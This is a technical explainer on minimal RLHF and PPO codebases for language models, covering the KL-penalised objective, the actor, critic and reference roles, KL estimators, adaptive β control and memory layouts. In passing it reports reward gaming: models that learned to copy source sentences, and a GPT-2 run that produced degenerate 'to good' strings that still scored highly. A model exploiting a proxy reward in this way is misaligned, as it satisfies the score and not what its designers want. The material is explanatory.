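# Minimal RLHF codebases and the design of reward models

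## What RLHF is and what a minimal codebase contains

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by sampling tokens one after another. Ordinary training raises the probability of text that somebody has already written. This works when good examples are easy to write, but less well for qualities like helpfulness or tone, which most people can recognise more easily than define. Before ChatGPT made RLHF famous, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They asked people questions, built a model of reward from the answers, and trained a pretrained language model against it.

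RLHF usually has three stages. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) still presents the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT in March 2022 as canonical. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example responses and the model learns to imitate them. The second provides a source of reward, which for InstructGPT was a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to give a prompt and response a single score. The third is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model.

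The source of reward is the part of this recipe that designers can vary most. When a program learns to play a video game, the reward is a fixed part of the game. In RLHF the designer supplies it, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* allows for a learned model of preferences or any other classification model. The chosen reward can fail to capture what the designer wants, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an early example. The researchers collected 60,000 human labels for summarisation, but they had asked the labellers only to make sure that summaries were accurate. The labellers preferred sentences copied straight from the source text, so the models learned to copy, which was not what the researchers wanted.

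### The objective

The reinforcement learning stage maximises one quantity:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $D$, $y$ is a response and $r$ is the score. The policy $\pi$ is the language model being trained, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The weight $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

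The KL divergence is the average of $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this difference is a sum over tokens. To estimate the divergence, a program needs only each token's log-probability under the policy and under the reference model.

Suppose that GPT-2, OpenAI's small 2019 language model, continues "This movie was really" with "great fun", and a sentiment classifier scores the result 0.95 out of 1. (The numbers are invented.) The policy gives "great" a probability of 0.40 and "fun" 0.06, while the reference model gives them 0.10 and 0.03. The log differences are 1.39 and 0.69, which sum to 2.08. With $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is 0.21, which leaves a total reward of 0.74. That beats a duller continuation that scores 0.60 and has no KL penalty. If $\beta$ is doubled,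 the total for "great fun" falls to 0.53, and the duller continuation has the higher reward.

For a policy flexible enough to take any shape, the maximum has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The effect of training therefore depends on the size of the score differences relative to $\beta$. If two responses differ by 0.5 in score, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by about 148 at $\beta=0.1$, and by about 1.6 at $\beta=1$. A value of $\beta$ that suits a classifier with scores between 0 and 1 may be quite wrong for a reward model with scores between −5 and 5. The formula also implies that the optimum only reweights responses the reference model could already write, so a response with zero probability under that model keeps zero probability.

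The same subtraction appears almost unchanged in working software. *PPO Trainer* documents PPO in TRL, an open-source training library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The trainer logs `objective/rlhf_reward`, which is the score minus $\beta$ times the summed per-token KL. According to the documentation, this number should keep going up if training works as intended. A rising curve is good evidence that the optimiser works, but very weak evidence that people would like the responses better, because the score is only a proxy for their judgement.

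According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, KL penalties have become less common as the field has moved towards training on reasoning problems with checkable answers, and many adaptations of RLHF code for that purpose turn them off.

### Four roles in a PPO program

In a program for the film example, the policy, also called the actor, is GPT-2. It receives "This movie was really" and samples a continuation one token at a time, with each token counting as an action. The reference model, which starts out identical to the policy, takes the same text as input and computes the probabilities it would have given those tokens, without generating any text itself.

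The reward source scores the finished text with a single number. Here it is a sentiment classifier, but it could be a reward model, a written rule or another language model acting as judge, because PPO needs only one number for each prompt and response.

The critic, or value model, predicts at each token the total reward still to come. After "really", the sentence could still turn out positive or negative, so a good critic might predict 0.5. After "great", it might predict 0.8. That jump helps identify which word earned the reward, which the classifier's single score at the end can't do. The advantage is the difference between how a token turned out and the critic's baseline prediction, and PPO uses it to determine which tokens to make more likely. Lambert explains that algorithms without a critic typically give every token in a response the same advantage.

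Training updates the policy and the critic but not the reference model or the reward model. TRL's PPO trainer has one argument for each role: `model`, `ref_model`, `reward_model` and `value_model`. If the user leaves out `ref_model`, the trainer uses a copy of the policy. Some programs use one network for two roles, and the reward can come from a line of Python instead of a network.

### What "minimal" means

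"Minimal" has no agreed definition. People use it for a program that has a few files and a small model, runs on one machine, and has code a reader can follow alongside the equations. GPT-2 suits this because its smallest version has 124 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, four complete copies of the weights take about two gigabytes, and training needs more memory for gradients and optimiser state.

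For learning, the most important property of a minimal codebase is that its code can be read alongside the equations. In Lambert's textbook, the basic reinforcement learning update takes three lines of code. The first adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, the second multiplies the sums by the advantages, averages them and flips the sign, and the third computes the gradients. Each line corresponds to a term in the derivation just above it. A large framework performs the same arithmetic, but a reader may have to read through several layers of classes to find it.

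A large codebase can still be clear. TRL implements more than 75 training methods, so it isn't minimal, but its maintainers have come to a similar view about how to write code. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) explains that they avoid shared class hierarchies and accept duplication, and two of their trainers match almost line for line. They had once built a general "judge" abstraction to unify ways of evaluating outputs, but hardly anyone used it.

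Readers cannot learn about scale from a minimal program. According to Lambert's December 2026 lecture, big reinforcement learning runs use more than 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks at a time, and the work at that level is mostly about engineering, stability and throughput. For example, large systems generate text with one piece of software and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. A program that samples and trains with the same code on one machine can largely avoid that problem, so its readers may never learn about it.

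### The main codebases

The first of these codebases is lm-human-preferences, OpenAI's code for the 2019 paper. According to its README, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms (*lm-human-preferences*), the code trains a reward model from human labels and then fine-tunes a language model against it. A single command can run both steps. One experiment trains GPT-2 to continue text in a physically descriptive way. The package has no tool for collecting labels, but OpenAI published the labels from its own experiments. OpenAI tested the code only on the smallest GPT-2, whereas the model in its announcement had 774 million parameters. The repository is now archived and depends on a 2019 version of TensorFlow, and OpenAI warns that the code may no longer work.

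The GitHub user vwxyzjn wrote *lm-human-preference-details* to be a "simple-to-read and minimal reference implementation" and to match the learning curves of OpenAI's original code. Matching the curves is useful because a PPO program with a mistake in it will often still learn something, so a known curve is one of the few checks a newcomer has.

TRL began as a research codebase around 2020. Its early documentation, in Hugging Face's *Trainer*, describes a PPO implementation that largely follows the structure of Ziegler and colleagues' work. For years its trainer did not require a particular source of reward. An older edition of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* allows a handcrafted rule, a metric or a reward model, and its full example is a notebook that trains GPT-2 on sentiment. Version 0.12 removed that trainer and gave its name to a newer one, according to the release notes in *Major and breaking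 changes*. The newer trainer takes a neural network as its reward model, so an old tutorial that passes in its own scores will not run without changes.

CarperAI, a research group initially inspired by TRL, built *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, or trlX, for large models. It uses one set of trainers for models of up to 20 billion parameters and another for larger ones. A companion library, autocrit, handles reward-model training, and another, CHEESE, handles the collection of human annotations. The code left for the user to write can be very short. In one example, the entire reward is a function that counts how often "cats" appears in the text.

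AllenAI's *RL4LMs* is a broad library, with four reinforcement learning algorithms, seven language tasks and more than 20 automatic measures that can serve as rewards, from word-overlap scores such as ROUGE to sentiment classifiers. For reward models trained on comparisons, it provides crowdsourcing templates for gathering the data and leaves the rest to the user. The library is more modular than small. Users assemble a run from a configuration file, which is convenient for experiments but less convenient for learning what one training step does.

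The teaching programs instead give up features to stay readable. Two with similar names, minChatGPT and minichatgpt, appeared within two weeks of each other in February 2023. minChatGPT is described as "a minimum example of aligning language models with RLHF similar to ChatGPT", and Ecosyste.ms dates its last update to September 2023. minichatgpt is an annotated tutorial on TRL that, according to its author's description on Ecosyste.ms, connects the PPO equations to the lines of code that implement them. Thom Foster's small PPO library, minRLHF, serves much the same readers, as do the RLHF exercises in ARENA, a course for people moving into AI safety engineering.

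Later codebases include RLHF_in_notebooks, which SourcePulse describes as three notebooks that take GPT-2 through the RLHF stages on film-review sentiment. RLHFlow's minimal-rl, which Ecosyste.ms dates to April 2025, appeared after the field had begun to move away from PPO. Lambert's textbook also has its own codebase for the algorithms it covers.

### Where PPO stands now

Hugging Face describes the history of the field as a series of changes in what counts as essential. PPO made it look standard to have a policy, a reference model, a learned reward model and a reinforcement learning loop. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, a critic or sampling during training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards came next, for tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. It brought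 back sampling during training, but often replaced the reward model with a deterministic check.

TRL's trainers reflect this history. Hugging Face released version 1.0 on 31 March 2026 with stable trainers for SFT, DPO, reward modelling, RLOO and GRPO. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compare each response with others to the same prompt instead of using a critic. Hugging Face had already moved the PPO trainer to the library's experimental section, where it warns that code may change or be removed in any release without notice. At least two other trainers have become stable since version 1.0, but Hugging Face's *TRL* still lists PPO as experimental. GRPO continues to get new features. For example, Dirhoussi (2026), in *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs*, describes a lighter way of sending updated weights between machines for version 1.14.

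Hugging Face promotes a method from "experimental" based on how many people use it relative to how much work it takes to maintain, so the label doesn't mean the method fails to work. In the company's own test of the PPO trainer, on a one-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts, a language-model judge preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, against 33.0% for the SFT model it started from.

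Recent evidence also offers some technical support for PPO. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares PPO with GRPO on control tasks, short mathematics problems and long tasks in a computer terminal, while varying the batch size, or the amount of data in each update. The comparison included more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds PPO Leads GRPO in Small-Batch Training as Gap Narrows* (2026). PPO's lead was clearest with small batches. With larger batches, GRPO matched or outperformed it, most often when PPO relied heavily on its critic's own predictions. A learner with one GPU is likely to use small batches, so the result is mildly encouraging for PPO in minimal codebases. However, none of the tasks used a reward model trained on human preferences, and the terminal experiments used only one training seed, so they can't show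 how much results vary between runs.

Teaching has changed more slowly than the libraries. In October 2026, *Build Your Own Post-training Pipeline* (Zhou, 2026) still took readers through SFT, a reward model and PPO.

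## One training step of a minimal PPO program

A PPO program repeats one cycle until training ends: it samples a batch of responses, uses it for several updates of the policy and the critic, and then discards it. In pseudocode, with array shapes on the right:

```python
# B responses, each with Q prompt tokens and T response tokens
tokens  = generate(policy, prompts)              # (B, Q+T)
old_lp  = token_logprobs(policy, tokens)         # (B, T)
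ref_lp  = token_logprobs(reference, tokens)      # (B, T)
values  = critic(tokens)                         # (B, T)
score   = reward_source(tokens)                  # (B,)

rewards = -beta * (old_lp - ref_lp)              # (B, T)
rewards[:, -1] += score                          # last token only
adv     = gae(rewards, values)                   # (B, T)
returns = adv + values                           # (B, T)

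for epoch in range(4):
    for i in shuffled_minibatches(B):
        ratio  = exp(token_logprobs(policy, tokens[i]) - old_lp[i])
        gain   = minimum(ratio * adv[i], clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) * adv[i])
        v_loss = 0.5 * (critic(tokens[i]) - returns[i]) ** 2
        step(policy, critic, loss = mean(-gain + c * v_loss))
```

Everything above the loop stays fixed while it runs. The equations are the same whether the critic is a separate network or a value head on the policy.

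### From text to token rewards

In OpenAI's 2019 experiments on writing style, prompts had 64 tokens and responses had 24, according to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which accompanies the lm-human-preference-details code. After sampling, the program runs the policy over all 88 tokens. At each position, GPT-2 returns a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The program converts these scores to log-probabilities and keeps only the log-probability of each response token. This reduces an array of shape (B, 88, 50257), where B is the batch size, to (B, 24).

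Off-by-one errors are easy to make here. The output at each position predicts the next token, so the slice for the response has to start at the last prompt token and exclude the final position. The critic's predictions need the same shift, because a token's baseline is the value predicted before the policy sampled that token.

In a small worked example from the same write-up, the prompt is "usually" and the response is ", he would", which GPT-2 splits into three tokens. The policy and the reference model are identical on the first batch, so every log-probability difference is zero. After a gradient step, the policy might have the values in the table below, which uses a score of 0.4 for the whole response and OpenAI's starting β of 0.15.

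| | "," | "he" | "would" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, policy | −3.6528 | −5.0406 | −3.2339 |
| Log-probability, reference | −3.3213 | −4.9980 | −3.8690 |
| Difference | −0.3315 | −0.0426 | 0.6351 |
| KL term, −β × difference | 0.050 | 0.006 | −0.095 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Reward | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.305 |

The policy now gives "would" a probability of 3.9%, up from 2.1% under the reference model, so the token receives a penalty of 0.095. The comma is less likely than under the reference model, so its penalty is negative and slightly increases the reward. Individual penalties can be negative because they are computed from sampled tokens, but their sum can't be negative when averaged over everything the policy might write.

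The minus sign in the KL term is essential, but the formula in Hugging Face's write-up omits it and adds β times the difference to the score. Taken literally, that formula gives rewards of −0.050, −0.006 and 0.495, and encourages the policy to move away from the reference model. Lambert's pseudocode includes the subtraction. A newcomer who copies the formula would probably see the KL rise quickly while the reward curve looked healthy.

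### Advantages and credit assignment

The program assigns the score of 0.4 to the last token, although the earlier tokens contributed to it. If the program trained the model on each token using only that token's own reward, the score would have no effect on the updates for the comma and "he". The program therefore has to pass the score back to earlier tokens, which reinforcement learning researchers call credit assignment.

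Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) does this in one backward pass over the response:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t,\qquad A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for token $t$, and $V_t$ is the critic's prediction before the policy chose that token. Both $V$ and $A$ are zero after the last token. $\delta_t$ compares the critic's prediction before the token with the reward plus its prediction afterwards, so it measures how much the token changed the expected total reward.

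The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Lambert reports that nearly all RLHF programs set it to 1, because the score is for the whole response and there is no good reason to give early tokens less credit.

The other constant, $\lambda$, controls how much the advantage relies on the critic. At $\lambda=1$, the advantage is the total reward that followed minus the critic's prediction. At $\lambda=0$, it is $\delta_t$, which uses the critic to estimate all reward after the next token. Lower values reduce noise but make the advantage more sensitive to the critic's errors. A common default for language models is 0.95.

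OpenAI's code starts the value head's weights at zero, so the critic at first predicts zero everywhere and $\delta_t$ equals $r_t$. With $\gamma=\lambda=1$, the advantages in the example are running totals from the right:

- "would": 0.305
- "he": 0.006 + 0.305 = 0.311
- the comma: 0.050 + 0.311 = 0.361

All three tokens get almost the same credit and differ only because of the KL terms. Until the critic has learned something, PPO behaves much like an algorithm without a critic. With $\lambda=0.95$ the advantages would be 0.305, 0.296 and 0.331. This choice of $\lambda$ matters more in longer responses. With an untrained critic, the first of 24 tokens would receive only 31% of the final score.

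A trained critic allows finer distinctions between tokens. In the film example, without the KL penalty, the advantage at $\lambda=1$ is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 for "great" and 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15 for "fun". "Fun" gets less credit because the critic already predicted a reward of 0.8 before it was added.

#### What happens when every token gets the score

In a small 2025 program that trains GPT-2 to write film reviews with a chosen sentiment, the developer tried copying the final score to every token so that each token would be rewarded immediately. The program used GAE, and the critic's loss exploded in two runs with different settings. From around the 60th of 200 rounds, the generated text deteriorated. One model, rewarded for positive sentiment, began to produce negative words. The other wrote strings of "to good" and "one good" that still scored about 0.95 out of 1.

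Copying a score of 0.95 to each of 24 tokens, with $\gamma=1$, makes the total reward still to come 22.8 at the first token and 0.95 at the last. The critic therefore has to predict mainly how many tokens are left. Its targets at the start of the response are 24 times too large, and because the value loss squares the error, an untrained critic's loss there is 576 times too large. The copied scores also carry no information about which words were good, since they are the same for every token.

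The developer blamed GAE for amplifying the reward and replaced it with one-step estimates, which amount to $\lambda=0$. This doesn't show that GAE is unsuitable for short responses, because neither failed run put the score on the last token alone. The developer listed that test as future work. Scoring more than the last token is an easy mistake because a reward model returns a number at every position. OpenAI's code keeps only the last token's number.

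### Updating the policy and the critic

The program now makes several passes over the batch. Hugging Face illustrates OpenAI's loop with a batch of eight responses and four passes. On each pass, the program shuffles the responses and splits them into two minibatches of four. To save memory, it processes each minibatch two responses at a time and adds up the gradients before updating the weights. The batch therefore yields eight updates, and each response contributes to four of them.

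After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. The probability ratio measures the change for each token:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The numerator of the probability ratio comes from the current policy, and the denominator comes from the log-probabilities recorded at sampling time. Those log-probabilities belong to the old policy, which changes with every batch. They are easy to confuse in code with the reference model's log-probabilities.

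PPO maximises the average over tokens of the clipped objective:

$$\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The usual value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The token "would" has an advantage of 0.305, so at a ratio of 1.1 its objective is 0.335, which rises if the token becomes more likely. At a ratio of 1.3, the unclipped term is 0.396 and the clipped term is 0.366. The objective is the smaller of the two, which no longer depends on the policy, so this token's gradient is zero. The program has already raised the token's probability by more than 20% based on one sample, and further increases require new samples.

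The minimum preserves the gradient when the policy has moved the wrong way. If updates for other tokens have lowered the ratio for "would" to 0.7, the unclipped term is 0.213 and the clipped term is 0.244. The minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the probability back up. For a negative advantage, the gradient instead vanishes when the ratio is below 0.8 and remains active when it is above 1.2.

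A token's ratio can still move outside the clipping range, because updates for other tokens also change it. Clipping also has no effect on the first update after sampling, when every ratio is exactly 1. According to Lambert, many people now run PPO on language models with one update per batch, so clipping never applies and the KL penalty is the main restraint. But Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, used four PPO iterations per batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, and one for its 405-billion-parameter model to keep training stable.

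The critic learns by ordinary regression. Its target is the advantage plus the prediction it made at sampling time, and the basic value loss is half the squared error:

$$L_V=\tfrac12\,(V_t-R_t)^2,\qquad R_t=A_t+V_t^{\text{old}}$$

In the example the old predictions are all zero, so the targets are 0.361, 0.311 and 0.305. OpenAI's code also clips the value loss. It computes the loss a second time with the new prediction held within a fixed distance of the old one, and uses the larger loss. If that distance is 0.2 and the critic's prediction for the comma has risen from 0 to 0.25, the unclipped prediction misses the target by 0.111 and the clipped one by 0.161. The program therefore uses the clipped loss, whose gradient is zero, and the critic stops learning from that token until the next batch.

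The constant $c$ in the pseudocode weights the value loss against the policy loss. Many programs also normalise the advantages first, one of the coding choices discussed later.

### Putting the KL penalty in the reward or in the loss

OpenAI's code subtracts the penalty from the reward, as in the worked example. The penalty then passes through GAE with the rest of the reward, and the program never differentiates it. A token's advantage therefore reflects the divergence it leads to later as well as its own. If an early word steers the response towards text the reference model would rarely write, the later penalties lower that word's advantage. The critic learns to predict the reward after these deductions.

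GRPO adds the penalty to the loss instead. The program recalculates it at every update, and its gradient acts on each token separately. The 2025 GPT-2 program also does this, though its calculation is more exact than usual. Rather than compare the two models on the sampled token alone, it sums over the whole vocabulary:

$$\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

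This removes the noise that comes from sampling one token at each position. It uses more memory, because the program has to keep 50,257 reference values per token instead of one, but that is manageable with GPT-2 and short responses.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that even with the exact sum, a separate loss for each token gives only part of the gradient for the whole response, because it ignores the token's effect on later ones. The correct gradient multiplies each token's term by the sum of the log-probability differences of that token and all later ones. OpenAI's arrangement does the same when $\gamma=\lambda=1$ and the program has not yet updated the policy on the batch.

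The same β can also have a different effect depending on whether the penalty is in the reward or in the loss. A program that normalises its advantages rescales a penalty in the reward along with the score, but not a penalty in the loss. A value copied from one kind of program to the other is therefore only a starting point for tuning.

### KL estimators and their gradients

Most programs have only the sampled tokens, so they estimate the KL. Practitioners use three formulas, called k1, k2 and k3, in which $d$ is the policy's log-probability of a token minus the reference model's. The table applies them to the worked example. Its last column treats each token separately and gives the average gradient for a program that includes the formula in the loss and differentiates it.

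| Estimator | Formula | "," | "he" | "would" | Sum | Average gradient when differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $d$ | −0.332 | −0.043 | 0.635 | 0.261 | Zero |
| k2 | $d^2/2$ | 0.055 | 0.001 | 0.202 | 0.258 | That of the intended KL |
| k3 | $e^{-d}-1+d$ | 0.062 | 0.001 | 0.165 | 0.227 | That of the KL with the two models swapped |

As a measurement, k1 is right on average but noisy. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, note that it can even be negative, which a true KL never is, and propose a less noisy alternative. In *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020), Schulman, first author of the PPO paper, describes k2, a trick he had used in various code, as a good though biased estimate. He then shows how to remove the bias while keeping the noise low, which gives k3. This estimate is never negative,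 but it is right on average only for tokens sampled from the policy itself, according to the documentation for a current library version, PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*.

A good estimate of the KL can still have a useless gradient. A change in the policy alters the KL in two ways: it changes $d$ for each token, and it changes which tokens the policy samples. Automatic differentiation, which deep-learning libraries use to compute gradients, sees only the first effect. For any estimator $k$, the full gradient is

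$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k\,\nabla\log\pi(y)]$$

and a program that differentiates the estimate gets only $\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]$. For k1, that term pushes down the probability of every sampled token by the same rule, whatever the reference model thinks of it. These pushes cancel on average, so k1 in the loss adds noise and no restraint at all. When the penalty is in the reward, the program computes the second term, $\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi]$, and for k1 that is the whole gradient.

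k2 and k3 differ most clearly in their gradients. Differentiating k2 multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability by $d$, while differentiating k3 multiplies it by $1-e^{-d}$. These factors are nearly equal for small $d$. For "would" they are 0.635 and 0.470. For a token that has become 100 times as likely as under the reference model, they are 4.6 and 0.99, and k3's factor stays below 1 however much more likely the token becomes. The penalty is mainly meant to prevent text the reference model would hardly ever have written, and that is where k3 in the loss is weakest compared with k2.

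#### What the experiments found

Tang and Munos tested the gradients on toy problems with 100 possible outputs. When they differentiated k1 to minimise the KL, the KL rose. When they combined k3 with a reward, training settled on a different policy from the one the objective defines. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β at 0.001, and k3 and the correct gradient gave similar reward for the same amount of KL. The policy had stayed close to the reference model, where the two directions of KL nearly agree. In a second experiment, they trained the 8-billion model to imitate a 70-billion model that was far from it at the start. k3 made little progress in this experiment, and the gradient for the whole response worked best.

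Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tried k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with checkable answers, using RLOO rather than PPO:

| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Stable, correct gradient | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Stable, despite a biased gradient |

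Putting k1 in the reward gave better models than putting k3 in the loss, the other stable combination. With Qwen at β = 0.05, the relative improvement averaged 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on university-level science questions outside the training subject. With Llama, it was about 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

Tang and Munos found a near-tie rather than gains like these, but they compared rewards at equal KL, whereas Shah and colleagues compared final accuracy at equal β. Shah and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as β fell, so part of the gap could come from k3 in the loss restraining the model more at the same β. The instability results are more convincing, because they fit the mathematics and appeared in both models. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) also reports instability with k1 in the loss, this time in diffusion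 language models, which don't write strictly one token after another. The KL estimate fell far below zero and the gradients grew out of control, while k2 stayed smooth.

For programs that put the penalty in the loss, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a hybrid called "k3+", which has k3's value but k2's gradient. All of these gradients become biased once the policy has moved away from the one that sampled the text, though k2's is generally less biased.

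None of this work used a reward model trained on human preferences, so the size of any benefit in RLHF is unknown. In any case, there is little reason to change a minimal PPO program in OpenAI's style, because it already has k1 in the reward and can log k3 as a less noisy measure of drift.

### The adaptive controller for β

A fixed β doesn't fix the KL, which also depends on how large the scores are and how long training lasts. Ziegler and colleagues instead chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β to reach it. After each batch, OpenAI's code computes

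$$e=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}-1,\ -0.2,\ 0.2\Big),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta\Big(1+e\,\frac{n}{H}\Big)$$

where $n$ counts the responses since the last adjustment and $H$ is the horizon, which makes adjustments slower as it grows. For the style tasks β started at 0.15, the target was 6 and the horizon was 10,000. Hugging Face describes the KL here as the distance from the "previous policy", but the controller tracks the distance from the reference model, as the formula in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* makes clear.

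The KL is summed over all the tokens in the response. For a 24-token response, a target of 6 is an average of 0.25 per token, so a typical sampled token is about 1.28 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

Suppose each batch has 500 responses and the KL has reached 9. That is 50% above the target of 6, but the controller clips the error to 0.2. The multiplier is 1 + 0.2 × 500/10,000 = 1.01, so β rises from 0.15 to 0.1515. At that rate, β takes about 70 batches, or 35,000 responses, to double. The controller adjusts β in proportion to the error only when the KL is between 4.8 and 7.2. Outside that range, β changes by the maximum of 1% per batch. The KL is near zero at the start of training, so the controller first lowers β, which lets the policy move more freely.

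The slow response prevents sudden jumps in β, but β can still be rising well after the policy has drifted. The developer of the GPT-2 program added such a controller while training for negative reviews. β fell to 0.76 by round 46 and then climbed. Between rounds 61 and 79 the average reward dipped, and some reviews that began with complaints turned to praise after a sentence or two. One run can't establish the cause, but a growing penalty would pull GPT-2 back towards its original preference for positive reviews. Because the controller changes the objective during the run, a fall in reward doesn't necessarily mean the optimiser has failed.

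Adaptive control is now less common. TRL dropped its controller when its maintainers rewrote the PPO trainer, and Lambert notes that open-instruct, AllenAI's post-training code, uses a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library still documents an adaptive controller based on OpenAI's code. A fixed β is simpler to implement and makes runs easier to compare, but the user has to monitor the KL because β controls how far the policy can exploit flaws in the reward.

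## How the actor, critic and reference model share or split memory

A PPO program can use a separate network for each of its four roles or a single network for all of them. The choice affects how large a model fits on a GPU and whether training the critic can disturb the policy.

### Four separate networks

The easiest layout to follow loads four complete networks. In the usual setup, as described in *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the policy and the reference model start as copies of the SFT model, and the critic starts as a copy of the reward model.

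The reference model and the reward model stay frozen, so each needs only its weights, at two bytes per parameter in 16-bit precision. A trained network usually needs 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a 32-bit copy of the weight (so that rounding doesn't erase small updates), and eight for the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps. With 7 billion parameters in each network, the total is

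$$\underbrace{7\times16}_{\text{policy}}+\underbrace{7\times16}_{\text{critic}}+\underbrace{7\times2}_{\text{reference}}+\underbrace{7\times2}_{\text{reward model}}=252\text{ GB}$$

A policy alone, with a rule-based reward, needs 112 GB. Removing the critic saves eight times as much memory as removing the reference model.

These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that a program keeps to compute gradients. For Llama 7B with 800-token sequences, Santacroce and colleagues estimated that full PPO would need 101 GB of activations on each of eight GPUs, even with one sequence per GPU, plus 112 GB for the models. The 112 GB is well below 252 GB because their software splits the optimiser's data across the GPUs. They scaled both figures up from a smaller model because full PPO didn't fit on their 80 GB GPUs.

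The main drawback of this layout is its memory use, but that hardly matters for a minimal codebase, because four copies of the smallest GPT-2 need only about 4.5 GB by the same calculation. The layout's benefit is that the critic's errors can affect the policy only through the advantage estimates.

### A value head on the policy

OpenAI's 2019 code, early versions of TRL and many GPT-2 programs make one network serve as both policy and critic. At each position, a transformer produces a vector called the hidden state, $h_t$. The language-model head turns this vector into a score for every possible next token. A value head turns the same vector into one number:

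$$V_t=w\cdot h_t+b$$

GPT-2's hidden state has 768 entries, so adding a linear value head to the actor adds 769 parameters, including the bias, whereas a separate critic adds 124 million. For a 7-billion-parameter model, sharing one model between the actor and critic takes 140 GB, including the reference model and reward model.

The layers below the two heads are called the trunk. The value loss for one token, $\tfrac{c}{2}(V_t-R_t)^2$, has two gradients that matter here:

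$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=c\,(V_t-R_t)\,h_t,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}=c\,(V_t-R_t)\,w$$

When the actor and critic share a trunk, the gradient of the value loss trains the value head and also changes trunk weights that the policy uses. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 after "This movie was really" and the target is 0.95. The value loss then moves the hidden state in the direction of $w$, the value head's weight vector, to raise the next prediction. This also changes the scores of all 50,257 tokens that could come next, and the value loss does not ensure that the tokens it makes more likely are good ones.

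If $w$ starts at zero, as in OpenAI's code, the first value update doesn't change the trunk. The interference grows with $w$ and also depends on the scale of the reward. If every score is ten times larger, then once the head has adapted, both the error and $w$ are ten times larger, so the gradient entering the trunk is 100 times larger. The policy's gradient barely changes if the program normalises its advantages. A value of $c$ that works for a sentiment classifier may therefore let the value loss dominate after a switch to a reward model with a wider range of scores.

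Gradient clipping can add to the problem. *S3AC* (2026), a method for training reasoning models with a critic, found that a new value head produced most of the critic's gradient early in training. Clipping the total gradient also shrank the trunk's much smaller share, so *S3AC* raised the critic's limit from 1 to 10. If the actor and critic shared a network and a single clipping limit, a large gradient in the value head would also shrink the policy's update.

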